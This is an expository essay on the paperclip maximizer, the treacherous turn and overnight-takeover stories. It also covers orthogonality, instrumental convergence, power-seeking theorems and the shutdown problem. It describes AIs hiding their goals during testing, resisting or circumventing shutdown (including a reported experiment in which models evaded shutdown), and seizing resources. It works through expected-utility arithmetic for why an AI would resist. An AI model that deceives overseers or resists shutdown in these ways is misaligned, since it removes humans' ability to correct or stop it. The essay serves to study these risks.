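# The paperclip maximizer, the treacherous turn and other early stories of sudden AI takeover

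## The stories and the ideas they rest on

The paperclip maximizer, the treacherous turn and the overnight takeover are three thought experiments, told as short stories, about how an artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity or seize control of its future for good. From about 2003 to 2018, they were the usual way of explaining why advanced AI might be dangerous. Two people did the most to shape them. Nick Bostrom is a Swedish philosopher who was then at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI researcher who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Each story takes about a minute to tell, and a listener can easily learn it without learning the argument behind it.

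### Three stories

In the paperclip maximizer story, a company that makes paperclips builds a very capable AI and tells it to make as many as it can. At first the AI runs the factory better than any manager could. Then it works out that it could make more paperclips if it were smarter, had all the world's steel and could not be switched off. It improves itself, and it kills everyone because people are in the way and their bodies contain usable atoms, though it doesn't hate them. It turns the Earth, and then a growing part of space, into paperclips and paperclip factories. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) introduced the example in two short passages, and retellings have since changed it a good deal.

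The treacherous turn, a story about testing, takes its name from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A laboratory builds an AI and keeps it in a sealed environment to see how it behaves. The AI seems helpful and honest and passes every test, so the laboratory gives it more computing power, then an internet connection, then real responsibilities. But the AI has had other aims all along, and it hid them because it understood early on that showing them would get it switched off. Once it is strong enough that nobody can stop it, it stops cooperating.

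In the overnight takeover story, best known in Yudkowsky's version, an AI about as able as its programmers learns on a Friday evening to improve its own code. Each improvement makes it better at improving code, and by Monday it is as far beyond the programmers as they are beyond mice. It designs proteins that fold into tiny machines, emails the DNA sequences to a firm that makes DNA to order, and persuades an unsuspecting person to mix the vials. This produces nanotechnology, machinery that works at the scale of molecules. The nanotechnology copies itself, spreads undetected and kills everyone at the same time.

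People often told the three stories as one. The paperclip maximizer supplies the motive, the treacherous turn explains why testing fails, and nanotechnology supplies the means. In all three, a single AI with a single goal, unrelated to anything humans care about, takes over suddenly and permanently. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, discussed this picture as the "brain in a box" in an interview with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*.

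Every part of the picture is an assumption, and writers who share the worry have dropped one or another of them. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* summarizes the usual case, in which a superintelligence manipulates people and invents overpowering technology. It then describes another, in which AIs no smarter than humans win because they soon rival humanity in numbers and resources. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry from the forum that Yudkowsky founded, says the paperclip outcome could happen without rapid self-improvement. In a society that has already handed most of its work to machines, a barely general AI might take over the rest with some narrow trick.

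Suddenness matters because it removes the chance to correct mistakes. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for newcomers, describes a slow alternative in which machines reach the level of an average person around 2070 and Einstein's level in 2120. That gives people fifty years to test the machines, reprogram them and work with them as equals.

### Goals and utility functions

A robot that cleans the floors of a flat is enough to explain the vocabulary.

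Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that is much better than even the most gifted people at almost everything, which includes doing original science, judging wisely and dealing with others. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify because it could only play chess. Nor does the scientific community, which Bostrom thinks is too loosely integrated to count as one intellect, since nobody can hold a conversation with it. Social skills matter to the stories because a machine that persuades better than any human needs no weapons at first. Bostrom thought that even a machine with nothing but a text terminal might talk its keepers into letting it out.

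An agent's *final goal* is what it wants for its own sake, and its *instrumental goals* are what it wants because they help it achieve the final one. (Older texts call final goals supergoals or top goals, and instrumental goals subgoals.) For the robot, a clean floor is the final goal and a charged battery is an instrumental one. For the owner, the clean floor is itself instrumental, because she wants it for the sake of herself and her children, who live on it. She would give it up at once if it endangered the children, but the robot has no such reason to stop unless someone gives it one.

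A *utility function* is a rule that gives every outcome a number, which the agent tries to make as large as it can. Agents seldom know for certain what their actions will lead to, so the standard theory has them weight the utility *U* of each outcome *o* by its probability and choose the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

$$EU(a)=\sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Suppose the robot's utility is minus the number of grams of dust on the floor by evening. If it starts sweeping now, it has a 90% chance of finishing with 2 grams left and a 10% chance that the battery dies with 30 grams left, for an expected utility of −(0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30) = −4.8. If it recharges first, it has less time to sweep and will certainly leave 3 grams, for a utility of −3. So it recharges, even though its utility function has no term for the battery. The robot can also do harm, because anything the function leaves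 out, such as the cat, the carpet or the neighbours' sleep, has no value in itself to the robot, however much the owner cares about it.

### Written goals and trained goals

A programmer can give the robot its goal by writing a line of code that computes grams of dust. The rest of the program searches for actions that lower that figure, and anyone can find out the robot's goal by reading the line. Much of the early literature describes AI roughly this way. In Bostrom's account, designers choose a superintelligence's motives. He argues that a machine with "a definite, declarative goal-structure with a clearly identified top goal" would keep that goal, and he recommends building one that way for this reason. According to the LessWrong Wiki entry, safe AI depends on someone explicitly programming human values into it, or at least programming in the ability to infer them.

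In training, engineers instead start with a neural network, a very large set of numbers that together turn an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as a movement of the wheels. The numbers are random at first, so the robot bumps into the furniture. The engineers let it run, a scoring rule grades the result, and an algorithm shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have raised the score. After millions of rounds, the robot cleans well. The engineers wrote the scoring rule, but they did not write whatever now steers the robot, which is spread across the numbers in a form that nobody can simply read off. It may be a goal or a set of habits that only looks like one.

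Developers build today's leading systems in this second way. They train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, then train it further on people's judgements of its answers and on tasks with checkable results. If a user types an order to make paperclips, the order is one more input to the trained network and does not become its utility function.

A system is misaligned when it pursues something its designers do not want. Suppose a cleaning robot's scoring rule counts only the dust its camera can see. The robot learns to push the dust under the rug and gets a perfect score. This is *outer misalignment*, in which the goal or reward that the designers specify is not what they want.

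Suppose they fix the rule and weigh the dust properly, but train the robot only in flats with pale floors. Removing dust from a pale floor also makes it look paler, so the scores are the same whether the network is pursuing cleanliness or paleness, and it may learn to pursue paleness. If it does, it will bleach the carpet in the first flat that has a dark one. Bleaching the carpet would have scored very badly under the rule, but the case never came up in training. This is called *inner misalignment*, which means that training gives the system a goal other than the one the designers specified.

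The difference between outer and inner misalignment affects how much of the old stories applies to present systems. Outer misalignment can occur whether a goal is written or trained, and it includes cases where a machine carries out a badly chosen order. Inner misalignment requires training, because when a line of code states the goal, the goal specified and the goal acquired are the same. An engineer who distrusts a written goal can reread it, but checking a trained goal depends mainly on watching the robot's behaviour, which was perfect in the pale flats.

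### Midas, the apprentice, Wiener and Minsky

The idea that a servant might ruin its master by carrying out an order is very old. In the Greek myth, King Midas asks the god Dionysus to make everything he touches turn to gold, and then finds that he cannot eat. This is a pure case of outer misalignment, since he gets exactly what he specified. But the gold has no plans, nothing hides from Midas, and the god takes the gift back when he begs. In the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, which Goethe made into a ballad in 1797, a boy enchants a broom to carry water while his master is away, cannot stop it, and almost drowns before the master comes home. This story adds speed, because the water rises faster than the boy can find the counter-spell. Like the gold, the broom has no mind of its own, and anyone who knows the spell can stop it with one word.

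Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), applied these tales to real automation. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he retold the apprentice's story and W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation money after factory machinery kills his son. He also gave his own example of a bottle factory run for maximum productivity, which may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if a machine acts too fast for people to step in, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

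Wiener's machines were closer to today's than Bostrom's were in that they learned from experience. His example was checkers programs that adjusted their strategy in light of past games and could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He also warned that a machine that learned war from war games might win on points at the cost of national survival, if the scoring rules did not match what the country wanted. He feared that people would understand their machines too late, but not that the machines would mislead them. He came near the idea of a mind with its own ends when he compared the intelligent machine to a clever Greek slave who ends up controlling his Roman master.

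Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, is usually credited with the story closest to the paperclip maximizer, in which an AI sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and takes over the Earth's resources to build computers for the task. The attribution is second-hand. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook reports that Minsky once suggested the idea, and Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that it "possibly originates" with him. Minsky (1984), the "Society of Mind" version of his epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, gives a broader warning that doesn't mention the Riemann hypothesis. He expected people to tell programs what they wanted and let the programs work out how to achieve it. He thought the ultimate risk would come with goal-achieving programs that make themselves more and more powerful,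 because "the slightest accident of careless design" could lead them to put their goals ahead of ours.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) works the example out in detail. The AI converts all the matter in the solar system into "computronium", matter that does nothing but compute, and exterminates humanity in the process. Yudkowsky described two ways this could happen. The AI might fail to look far enough ahead to notice the harm. This did not worry him much, because an AI clever enough to convert the solar system would be clever enough to notice, and if such mistakes were a serious problem, harmless ones would appear in the laboratory first. Or the designers might make the proof the AI's only final goal, which he called "sheer gibbering stupidity". His explanation of this mistake also applies to the owner of the cleaning robot. The designers make one of their own subgoals the machine's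 supergoal, and so lose the context that somebody has to be there to receive the proof and that nobody wants it "badly enough to kill six billion people".

His reassurance about the laboratory works only if the machine does not hide its mistakes. Yudkowsky saw this problem too and proposed that a young AI follow a flat rule against concealing its actions or thinking from its programmers. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI catastrophe, finds an earlier example of the treacherous turn in Thomas J. Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P-1*. The novel's self-improving program fakes its own death to grow in secret and later turns on people.

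### The main texts, 1965 to 2025

- **1965:** I. J. Good, a British mathematician, gives the name "intelligence explosion" to the process in which machines design ever better machines.
- **1993:** Vernor Vinge's essay on the singularity predicts the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years.
- **2001:** *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* treats an AI's goals as a problem of engineering.
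- **2003:** Bostrom publishes the paperclip example.
- **2008:** Steve Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" argues that AIs with very different goals would seek resources and their own survival.
- **2008:** Yudkowsky's "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" puts the case for sudden takeover in an Oxford University Press volume.
- **2013:** Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, an economist and a believer in fast takeoff, publish their dispute as a book.
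- **2014:** Bostrom's *Superintelligence* names the treacherous turn and makes the whole case at book length.
- **2019:** Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* makes the same risk "not sound weird", in the judgement of Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020).
- **2019:** Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in "Risks from Learned Optimization", give inner misalignment its standard account.
- **2025:** Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retell the takeover story for AIs that come out of training.

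## The argument behind the paperclip maximizer

Written out as an argument, the paperclip story has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A superintelligence could have a worthless final goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible.
2. Almost any final goal gives an agent reason to gain resources, to survive and to keep that goal.
3. Human survival has no weight in the paperclip goal.
4. The AI is strong enough to prevail over anyone who tries to stop it.
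5. So humans die as a side effect of paperclip production.

If the premises hold, an AI of this kind would kill everyone once built. They don't establish whether anyone will build one, because the first premise is only that such a goal is possible. Predicting that it will happen requires a further claim about which goals real AIs are likely to end up with. Whether an AI could prevail over humans is a separate question, which the overnight takeover story is meant to answer.

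### Intelligence and final goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the name *orthogonality thesis* to the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. (A point on a graph can move along one of two orthogonal, or perpendicular, axes without moving along the other.) By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and he thinks a search for good plans can serve any goal. For example, if a programmer flips one sign in the code that a chess program uses to score positions, the program will search for losing moves as thoroughly as it used to search for winning ones. Bostrom's own examples include a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. He thought such a machine would be easier to build than one with human values.

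He allowed some exceptions. A mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long, and a very simple system may have no room for complicated motives. He also noted that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, so it doesn't follow that designers could easily give a superintelligence whatever goal they liked.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. In the weak form, at least one possible agent pursues paperclips intelligently. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted or inefficient, because pursuing a goal is no harder than working out how to achieve it. If aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip, for example, people would have no special trouble planning how to make them. They would buy steel mills and still remember to eat lunch,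 and they would hardly need to think about the money when working out how to make clips. An agent that wanted clips for their own sake could reason in the same way. The thesis doesn't cover incoherent goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even.

Paperclips are easy to plan for, but an agent might still stop wanting them after thinking hard about itself. The Arbital entry addresses this possibility with a comparison to Gandhi. He would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he would judge it by his current values. A paperclip maximizer would judge a new goal by how many paperclips were likely to result, so it would refuse too.

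Moral realists, who hold that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks, can object that a superintelligence would discover which things are good and stop maximizing paperclips. It would have to master mathematics to take over the world, and a mind that can discover abstract truths of that kind ought to be able to discover that suffering matters and paperclips don't. On this view, being able to picture a brilliant paperclip maximizer proves little, since people can also picture a brilliant biologist who rejects evolution.

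Bostrom replies that a mind could know what is good without being moved by it. David Hume thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act without some desire, and if he was right, a superintelligence could know every moral fact and keep making paperclips. Bostrom's argument can also work if Hume was wrong, because a sufficiently strong desire could override any motivation that moral facts provide, or a mind could plan superbly while lacking the faculty that grasps them. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit calls this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but the man could be excellent at planning either way.

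A realist can fairly object that Bostrom gets this result by defining intelligence narrowly. The Arbital entry answers that the definition makes no difference to the danger, because a machine able to surround a star with solar collectors is just as powerful whether or not philosophers call it intelligent. The strong form of the thesis would still be false if, in fact, an agent could keep wanting paperclips only by having a blind spot that also made it worse at science or strategy. The example of the aliens is a reason to doubt that such a blind spot is necessary, since people who wanted the aliens' money could make paperclips well without one.

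### Goals that selection and training favour

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a forum essay of April 2026, grants that a paperclip maximizer is possible but denies that anything like it would come about. It argues that when agents compete and improve themselves, those that value intelligence and open options for their own sake will tend to beat those with a fixed and petty goal. An AI that pursues paperclips has to keep translating the everyday concept "paperclip" into new terms as its understanding of physics changes, and its rivals don't have this extra work.

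Defenders of orthogonality reply that a paperclip maximizer can do science and gather computing power as means to its end, and can do so just as well as a rival that values them for their own sake. The essay answers that selection also favors goals that survive long reflection and repeated self-modification. It offers analogies for this, mainly from human evolution, and names observations that would count against it, such as increasingly capable models that keep their literal training targets as their picture of the world changes. It also concedes that an AI with a petty goal might need to win only once if it gained enough of a lead to suppress all competition, though keeping that lead would itself take great intelligence.

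Even if the essay's objection is right, it changes only what the AI would make out of the planet, and people are no safer. An AI devoted to expanding its own intelligence would have as much use for the Earth's atoms as one devoted to paperclips, and the essay does not claim that it would be kind to people.

Training is a more immediate kind of selection. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, describes a "behavioral selection model", in which a pattern of thought survives training if the behaviour it produces leads training to keep it. This only partly limits an AI's possible goals, because quite different motives can produce the same well-rewarded behaviour. An AI may want the reward itself, or it may want something else and earn the reward along the way, as the robot trained in pale flats could.

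The orthogonality thesis therefore supports less than people sometimes claim. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, another forum essay, argues that writers on AI risk defend the modest claim that intelligence and bad goals can go together, then reason as if intelligence and goals had almost no relationship in practice. The criticism is fair where it applies. The modest claim does rule out the idea that any machine clever enough to be dangerous would automatically be good, but it doesn't show how likely a particular training method is to produce a bad goal.

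### Resources, survival and an unchanged goal

The premise about resources and survival is called *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. Stephen Omohundro made the pioneering case for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". A goal-seeking system would try to understand and improve its own workings. As it did so, it would turn its goals into an explicit utility function and protect that function from change. It would also try to avoid harm to itself, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro allowed for exceptions, including systems that would want to alter their utility functions.

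Bostrom disliked the word "drive", because it suggests an urge. Nobody has a drive to file a tax return, he pointed out, but most people have good reason to file one. His own list has five items, and a paperclip maximizer has a reason for each:

- **Self-preservation:** if the AI is still running next year, it can make more clips.
- **Keeping its final goal:** if someone gives it a different goal, its future self will stop making clips.
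- **Cognitive enhancement:** a smarter AI finds better ways of making clips.
- **Better technology:** improved machinery gets more clips out of each tonne of steel.
- **Resources:** clips take matter and energy.

Bostrom thought that keeping its goal would matter even more to an AI than survival. Software can copy itself or move to another computer, so a paperclip maximizer could let one machine shut down as long as another carried on with the same goal. He also argued that expanding into space would take almost none of an AI's resources once it could build one self-copying spacecraft. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet would then have reason to collect matter from elsewhere for defences and extra computers.

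Each item has exceptions, and Bostrom himself gives many of them. An agent with access to good advice may have little need to be clever, and one that wants others to trust it may give itself the goal of keeping promises. An agent among equally strong rivals may lose more than it gains by expanding. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds the case of two AIs with the same goal, where the weaker might destroy itself so that the stronger can pursue the goal without interference.

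### Power as a theorem

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney examines how much of the idea holds up mathematically. He considers an agent that maximizes expected utility over a finite series of choices and chance events, with at least three possible final outcomes. To represent complete ignorance about the agent's goals, he draws its utility function at random. The draw must not favour any outcome in advance, and it must allow every pattern of preferences except indifference to everything.

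He measures power by the range of *lotteries* an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the larger position. If the extra lotteries are no use to the agent, it chooses either position with equal probability. If the larger position extends the choices in every direction, so that any agent can do at least slightly better there, the agent chooses it with probability 1. It would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there.

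Survival roughly fits this scheme. An AI that stays switched on can still choose to do nothing, so it has the one option it would have if switched off, and others as well. Free information fits too, since an agent can always ignore what it has learned. Money, energy and computing power fit less neatly, because they may not help with every goal.

Most real choices make some outcomes easier to reach and others harder, and the results are weaker for these choices. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes and have a choice of two positions. In the shielding position, it can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with probability 1/3 each. In the aiming position, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each. An agent with a utility of 1 for three outcomes and 0 for the fourth prefers shielding, which gives it an expected utility of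 1 rather than 5/6. An agent with a utility of 1 for a single outcome and 0 for the rest prefers aiming, which gives it 1/2 rather than 1/3. Which position is more powerful therefore depends on what the agent wants. Tarsney uses an example of this kind to prove that no ranking of all positions by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are completely unknown.

Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance at absolute or nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost at will. Nearly every agent would find that attractive unless its prospects were already excellent or the attempt required giving up a great deal. The AI in the paperclip story is in this position. Tarsney thinks the theorems may predict little about an AI that lacks such a chance because it has many strong rivals.

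One agent can gain power in Tarsney's sense without another losing any. If friends are ordering a pizza and will all go along with whatever anyone suggests, each has absolute power over the toppings. When agents want different things and won't defer to one another, one's gain in power is more likely to be another's loss, but Tarsney leaves the exact conditions for later work. He also assumes that the agent's goal is random, and doesn't claim that training produces anything like a random goal.

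### Wanting power and taking over

David Thorstad, also a philosopher, argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that even a sound theorem about the usefulness of power would leave most of the paperclip argument unproven. He separates three claims that writers often treat as one: that power is useful for achieving many goals, that many intelligent agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The paperclip argument needs the third. Money, for example, would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

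Thorstad's main mathematical target is a set of 2021 theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They show that, for most ways of shuffling an agent's rewards among possible states, the agent tends to do better by keeping its options open. An agent can't leave the shutdown state, so most shufflings favour avoiding it. Thorstad replies that an agent acts on its actual values, not shuffled versions of them. He gives the example of helping an old lady across the street when he could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her. Adding such harmful options makes more shufflings favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

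He also proposes replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave, in which it does things like count sheep. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that agents will tend to enter it. So either there is an easy way to make AIs harmless, or counting states is a poor guide to what an agent will do. This is a serious problem for the theorems, but it doesn't affect the simpler point that an AI with an unbounded desire for paperclips would rather make them than enter Dreamland.

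Thorstad is less convincing on language models. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence against the old picture of a machine too literal to understand its orders, but only weak evidence about what the machine would do, because a system that understood morality without caring about it could give the same answer.

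In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) asks whether people could switch off an AI that was about to cause a catastrophe. He accepts that many goals give an agent some reason to stay on. But an agent may have several goals, and if respect for human wishes is among them, a request to shut down gives it a reason to comply. The request is also evidence, since people who urgently want a machine off may know about a danger it has missed. Anyone who argues that the AI would resist anyway has to assume that it cares very little about people or badly misjudges them.

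Thorstad examines a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that treats every reward function consistent with an agent's training as equally likely. He objects that this leaves the agent with no idea what to do in any new situation. A person who has learned not to steal doesn't need a separate lesson about not stealing an unattended albino snake, and he thinks current AI systems generalize in much the same way.

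There is also some experimental evidence. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would lead to their being shut down. Three of them, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When the instruction took priority over everything else, Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs. A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them how to shut down or explaining why they should. Thorstad points out that nothing serious was at stake in the task and that unclear instructions explain much of the result. The experiment shows that a model can work around a shutdown when its only task is to finish a set of math problems, which is roughly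 what instrumental convergence predicts, but it didn't measure how much a model would sacrifice to stay on.

### A gamble on the whole Earth

Some arithmetic shows why the original story requires so few assumptions about its AI besides the goal. Suppose the paperclip company plans to switch the AI off at the end of the month. If the AI accepts this, the factory will certainly finish its current order of a billion clips. If it resists, it has a 1% chance of defeating everyone and turning the planet into paperclips, and a 99% chance of losing, in which case the company scraps the order and there are no clips.

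The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10²⁷ grams, enough for 6 × 10²⁷ clips of one gram each if the AI can make clips out of anything. If its utility is simply the number of clips, its choices are worth

$$EU(\text{accept}) = 10^{9}$$

$$EU(\text{resist}) = 0.01 \times 6\times10^{27} + 0.99 \times 0 = 6\times10^{25}$$

Resisting is better by a factor of 60 million billion. The AI would resist even if its chance of winning were one in a billion billion. An AI can therefore have a motive to attack long before it is strong enough to win, though people die only if it succeeds.

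The result depends on counting every clip as equally valuable. Suppose instead that each tenfold increase in the number of clips adds the same amount of utility, so that a billion clips are worth 9 and the whole Earth about 27.8. The gamble is then worth 0.01 × 27.8, or about 0.28, which is less than 9, so the AI accepts shutdown. It would resist only if its chance of winning were above roughly one in three. The instruction "make paperclips" is compatible with either utility function. But the second AI would also get more utility from converting the whole Earth, and a superintelligence might well have better odds than one in three.

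The same calculation can test the premise that human survival has no weight. The AI that counts every clip equally could also value each of eight billion people at some number of clips. A 1% chance of killing everyone would then outweigh the expected gain of 6 × 10²⁵ clips only if each person were worth more than about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ clips, or 750 billion tonnes of them. An AI that valued a human life at a million tonnes of paperclips would still take the gamble.

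Thorstad calls this kind of failure "rapid swamping", in which an agent cares about people but can gain enough towards some other goal to outweigh the harm to them. He asks why anyone should expect AIs to have such lopsided values. In this example, the swamping happens because the goal has no ceiling, so a small amount of concern for people doesn't prevent it. If the value of extra clips levelled off, far less concern could be enough.

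### A million paperclips

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that asking an AI for fewer paperclips might not make it stop. He considered the goals of making at least one million clips, exactly one million, and about one million. Once the AI has made the clips, it can use any spare resources to check that it really has. Bostrom had already given this reason in a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will* about an AI that has to make 32 paperclips.

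Suppose the AI's utility is 1 if it has met its target and 0 if it hasn't. After making the last clip, it is 99.9% sure of success. A recount would raise its confidence to 99.99%, and another would raise it to 99.999%. Each recount adds a tenth as much expected utility as the one before, but it always adds some, and the AI has no other goal to spend its time on. It could go on to build better cameras, build more computers to check the cameras for faults, and put a guard around the warehouse.

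If the target is at least a million, the AI can also make spare clips in case some are defective. If the target is exactly a million, spares would overshoot it, so the AI has even more reason to count carefully. If the target is about a million, the AI can tolerate small counting errors, but it can still doubt whether its sensors work or whether the clips meet the specification.

A modest target does make the AI much more cautious, however. If it were offered the same gamble, with a 1% chance of conquering the Earth and a 99% chance of losing every clip, it would decline, because it is already 99.9% sure of success and fighting would cut that to about 1%. The remaining danger is an AI so strong that it could take over with almost no risk to its million clips. Bostrom sets a similar condition: the AI keeps acquiring resources if doing so has no relevant downside and no other action has higher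 expected utility.

### Goals with bounded effort

People who want a million paperclips do stop, usually because they have other things to do. Designers might try to give an AI a similar reason to stop by penalizing effort. In the recounting example, they could subtract 0.0001 from the AI's utility for every recount. The first recount improves its chance of success by 0.0009, so it is worth doing. The next would improve it by only 0.00009, less than the penalty, so the AI stops. A purer case is an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, which LessWrong Wiki mentions as one of the exceptions to the usual drives.

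Effort is hard to define. If the AI is penalized only for its own recounts, it can build a second machine to do the counting. If it is penalized for using electricity, it can use up something else. Designers would have to list every kind of effort that matters, which is the same problem they face in listing everything people value.

They might instead tell the AI to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of producing a million clips. This rule removes the pressure towards extreme plans but doesn't rule them out. Running the factory for a month would satisfy it, but so would seizing every steel mill in the country, and the rule gives the AI no reason to prefer the less drastic plan.

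A different approach is to limit the AI's interest in staying on. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents in small grid-shaped games to collect as many coins as they could in the time available, without preferring longer or shorter games. In his example, a game lasts two steps, but an agent can press a button to add three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins on the board. An agent that is neutral about length chooses at random between the short game and the long one, and would still do so if the long game offered a thousand coins.

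Such an agent would not fight to prolong its life to make more paperclips, although in these games it still extends its life about half the time. Thorstad objects that the agent gives up useful work whenever more time would help. The company in the story wants a great many paperclips, and it would have to accept a less productive machine to get this protection.

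## Where the paperclip story came from and how it is misread

The argument so far starts with an AI that already wants paperclips, and it doesn't depend on how the AI came to want them. People retelling the story have therefore added their own explanations, mostly one of three. These differ in who is to blame for the disaster and what the remedy would be.

### Three readings

In the version most people know, a factory owner tells an AI to make as many paperclips as it can, and it carries on long after the owner would have wanted it to stop. On this *instructed-goal reading*, the machine does what its designers built it to do. Either the owner gave a careless order, or the designers built a machine that takes orders too literally. Better instructions might prevent the disaster, and so might a machine that checks with people before doing anything drastic.

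In the *arbitrary-goal reading*, paperclips stand for anything worthless, and the story illustrates only that a very intelligent mind could want such a thing. This reading leaves out how the AI got its goal, and it has no owner or designers who could make a mistake. It includes a warning not to rely on an AI becoming good by becoming clever, but no remedy.

On the *learned-goal reading*, the developers want a sensible AI, such as a research assistant that obeys its users, and they train it until it behaves well. But training leaves the AI with some other goal, which it can satisfy most efficiently by making vast numbers of tiny objects shaped like paperclips, even though nobody asked for paperclips. The developers' mistake was to rely on a training method whose results they couldn't check, and more careful instructions would not have prevented this. They needed a method that reliably produces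 the intended goal, or a way to find out what goal a network has.

If the AI was instructed to make paperclips, the story is usually about outer misalignment, like the robot that pushed the dust under the rug. If making paperclips is instead a goal the AI learned in training, the story is about inner misalignment, like the robot that bleached the carpet.

It matters whether the story was originally meant to be about an instructed goal or a learned one, because an easy objection applies only to the first. Someone who has heard only the instructed-goal version can reply that nobody would give such a stupid order to such a powerful machine, and that if they did, a clever machine would know what they meant.

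### Who thought of it first

On 11 March 2003, in a post to the Extropians mailing list for enthusiasts of radical future technology, Yudkowsky described hostile AIs as "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this seems stupid to people only because they have a full human moral outlook. He mentioned paperclips in passing and did not explain how an AI might acquire such a goal. Nobody has publicly confirmed an earlier use of the example.

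Bostrom presented *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* at InterSymp 2003, a conference in Baden-Baden, Germany, from 28 July to 2 August. Archived copies of his website suggest that he put the paper online that week or just after. But conferences collect papers months ahead, so he may have written the passage before March. Bostrom cites Yudkowsky for *Creating Friendly AI* and for an experiment on whether a confined AI could talk its way out, but he credits nobody for the paperclips. The two men clearly knew each other's work. Either could have picked up the example from the other in conversation, or they could have thought of it separately.

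Yudkowsky believes he came up with the paperclip story. "As far as I know, it's me," he said on Sam Harris's podcast in February 2018. In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find an older message of his. He remembered it describing a loss of control over an AI's utility function, which turned out to be easiest to satisfy with tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. There is no public sign that anyone has found the message. If it exists, it could settle both what he originally meant and who came first.

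People worked out these dates by searching old archives, and the most detailed search relied on an AI model. That search made at least one mistake, dating the first mention of paperclips on SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky founded, to June 2004. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, was already using the example there on 15 February of that year, and he had used it earlier in the same exchange. So the search could also have missed something older than March 2003.

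The February message also gives some idea of the machine he was picturing. Keith Henson, another member of the list, had suggested that the AI might think about what paperclips are for, then switch from metal to plastic, branch out into report covers, and finally replace paper with magnetic storage. Henson's AI cares about keeping documents together, as a person would. Yudkowsky asked why any of this would matter to a mind that only wanted paperclips.

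In the same exchange Yudkowsky said that such an AI would keep the same goal however much it learned. He guessed that Henson was thinking of something like "reinforcement on neural nets", which doesn't cleanly separate a system's knowledge from its goals. So in early 2004 his paperclip AI had a distinct utility function, and he regarded a trained neural network as a different sort of design. His only comment on where the goal might come from was that people who want something else "should not build a paperclip optimization process".

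### Bostrom's programmers and Bostrom's factory

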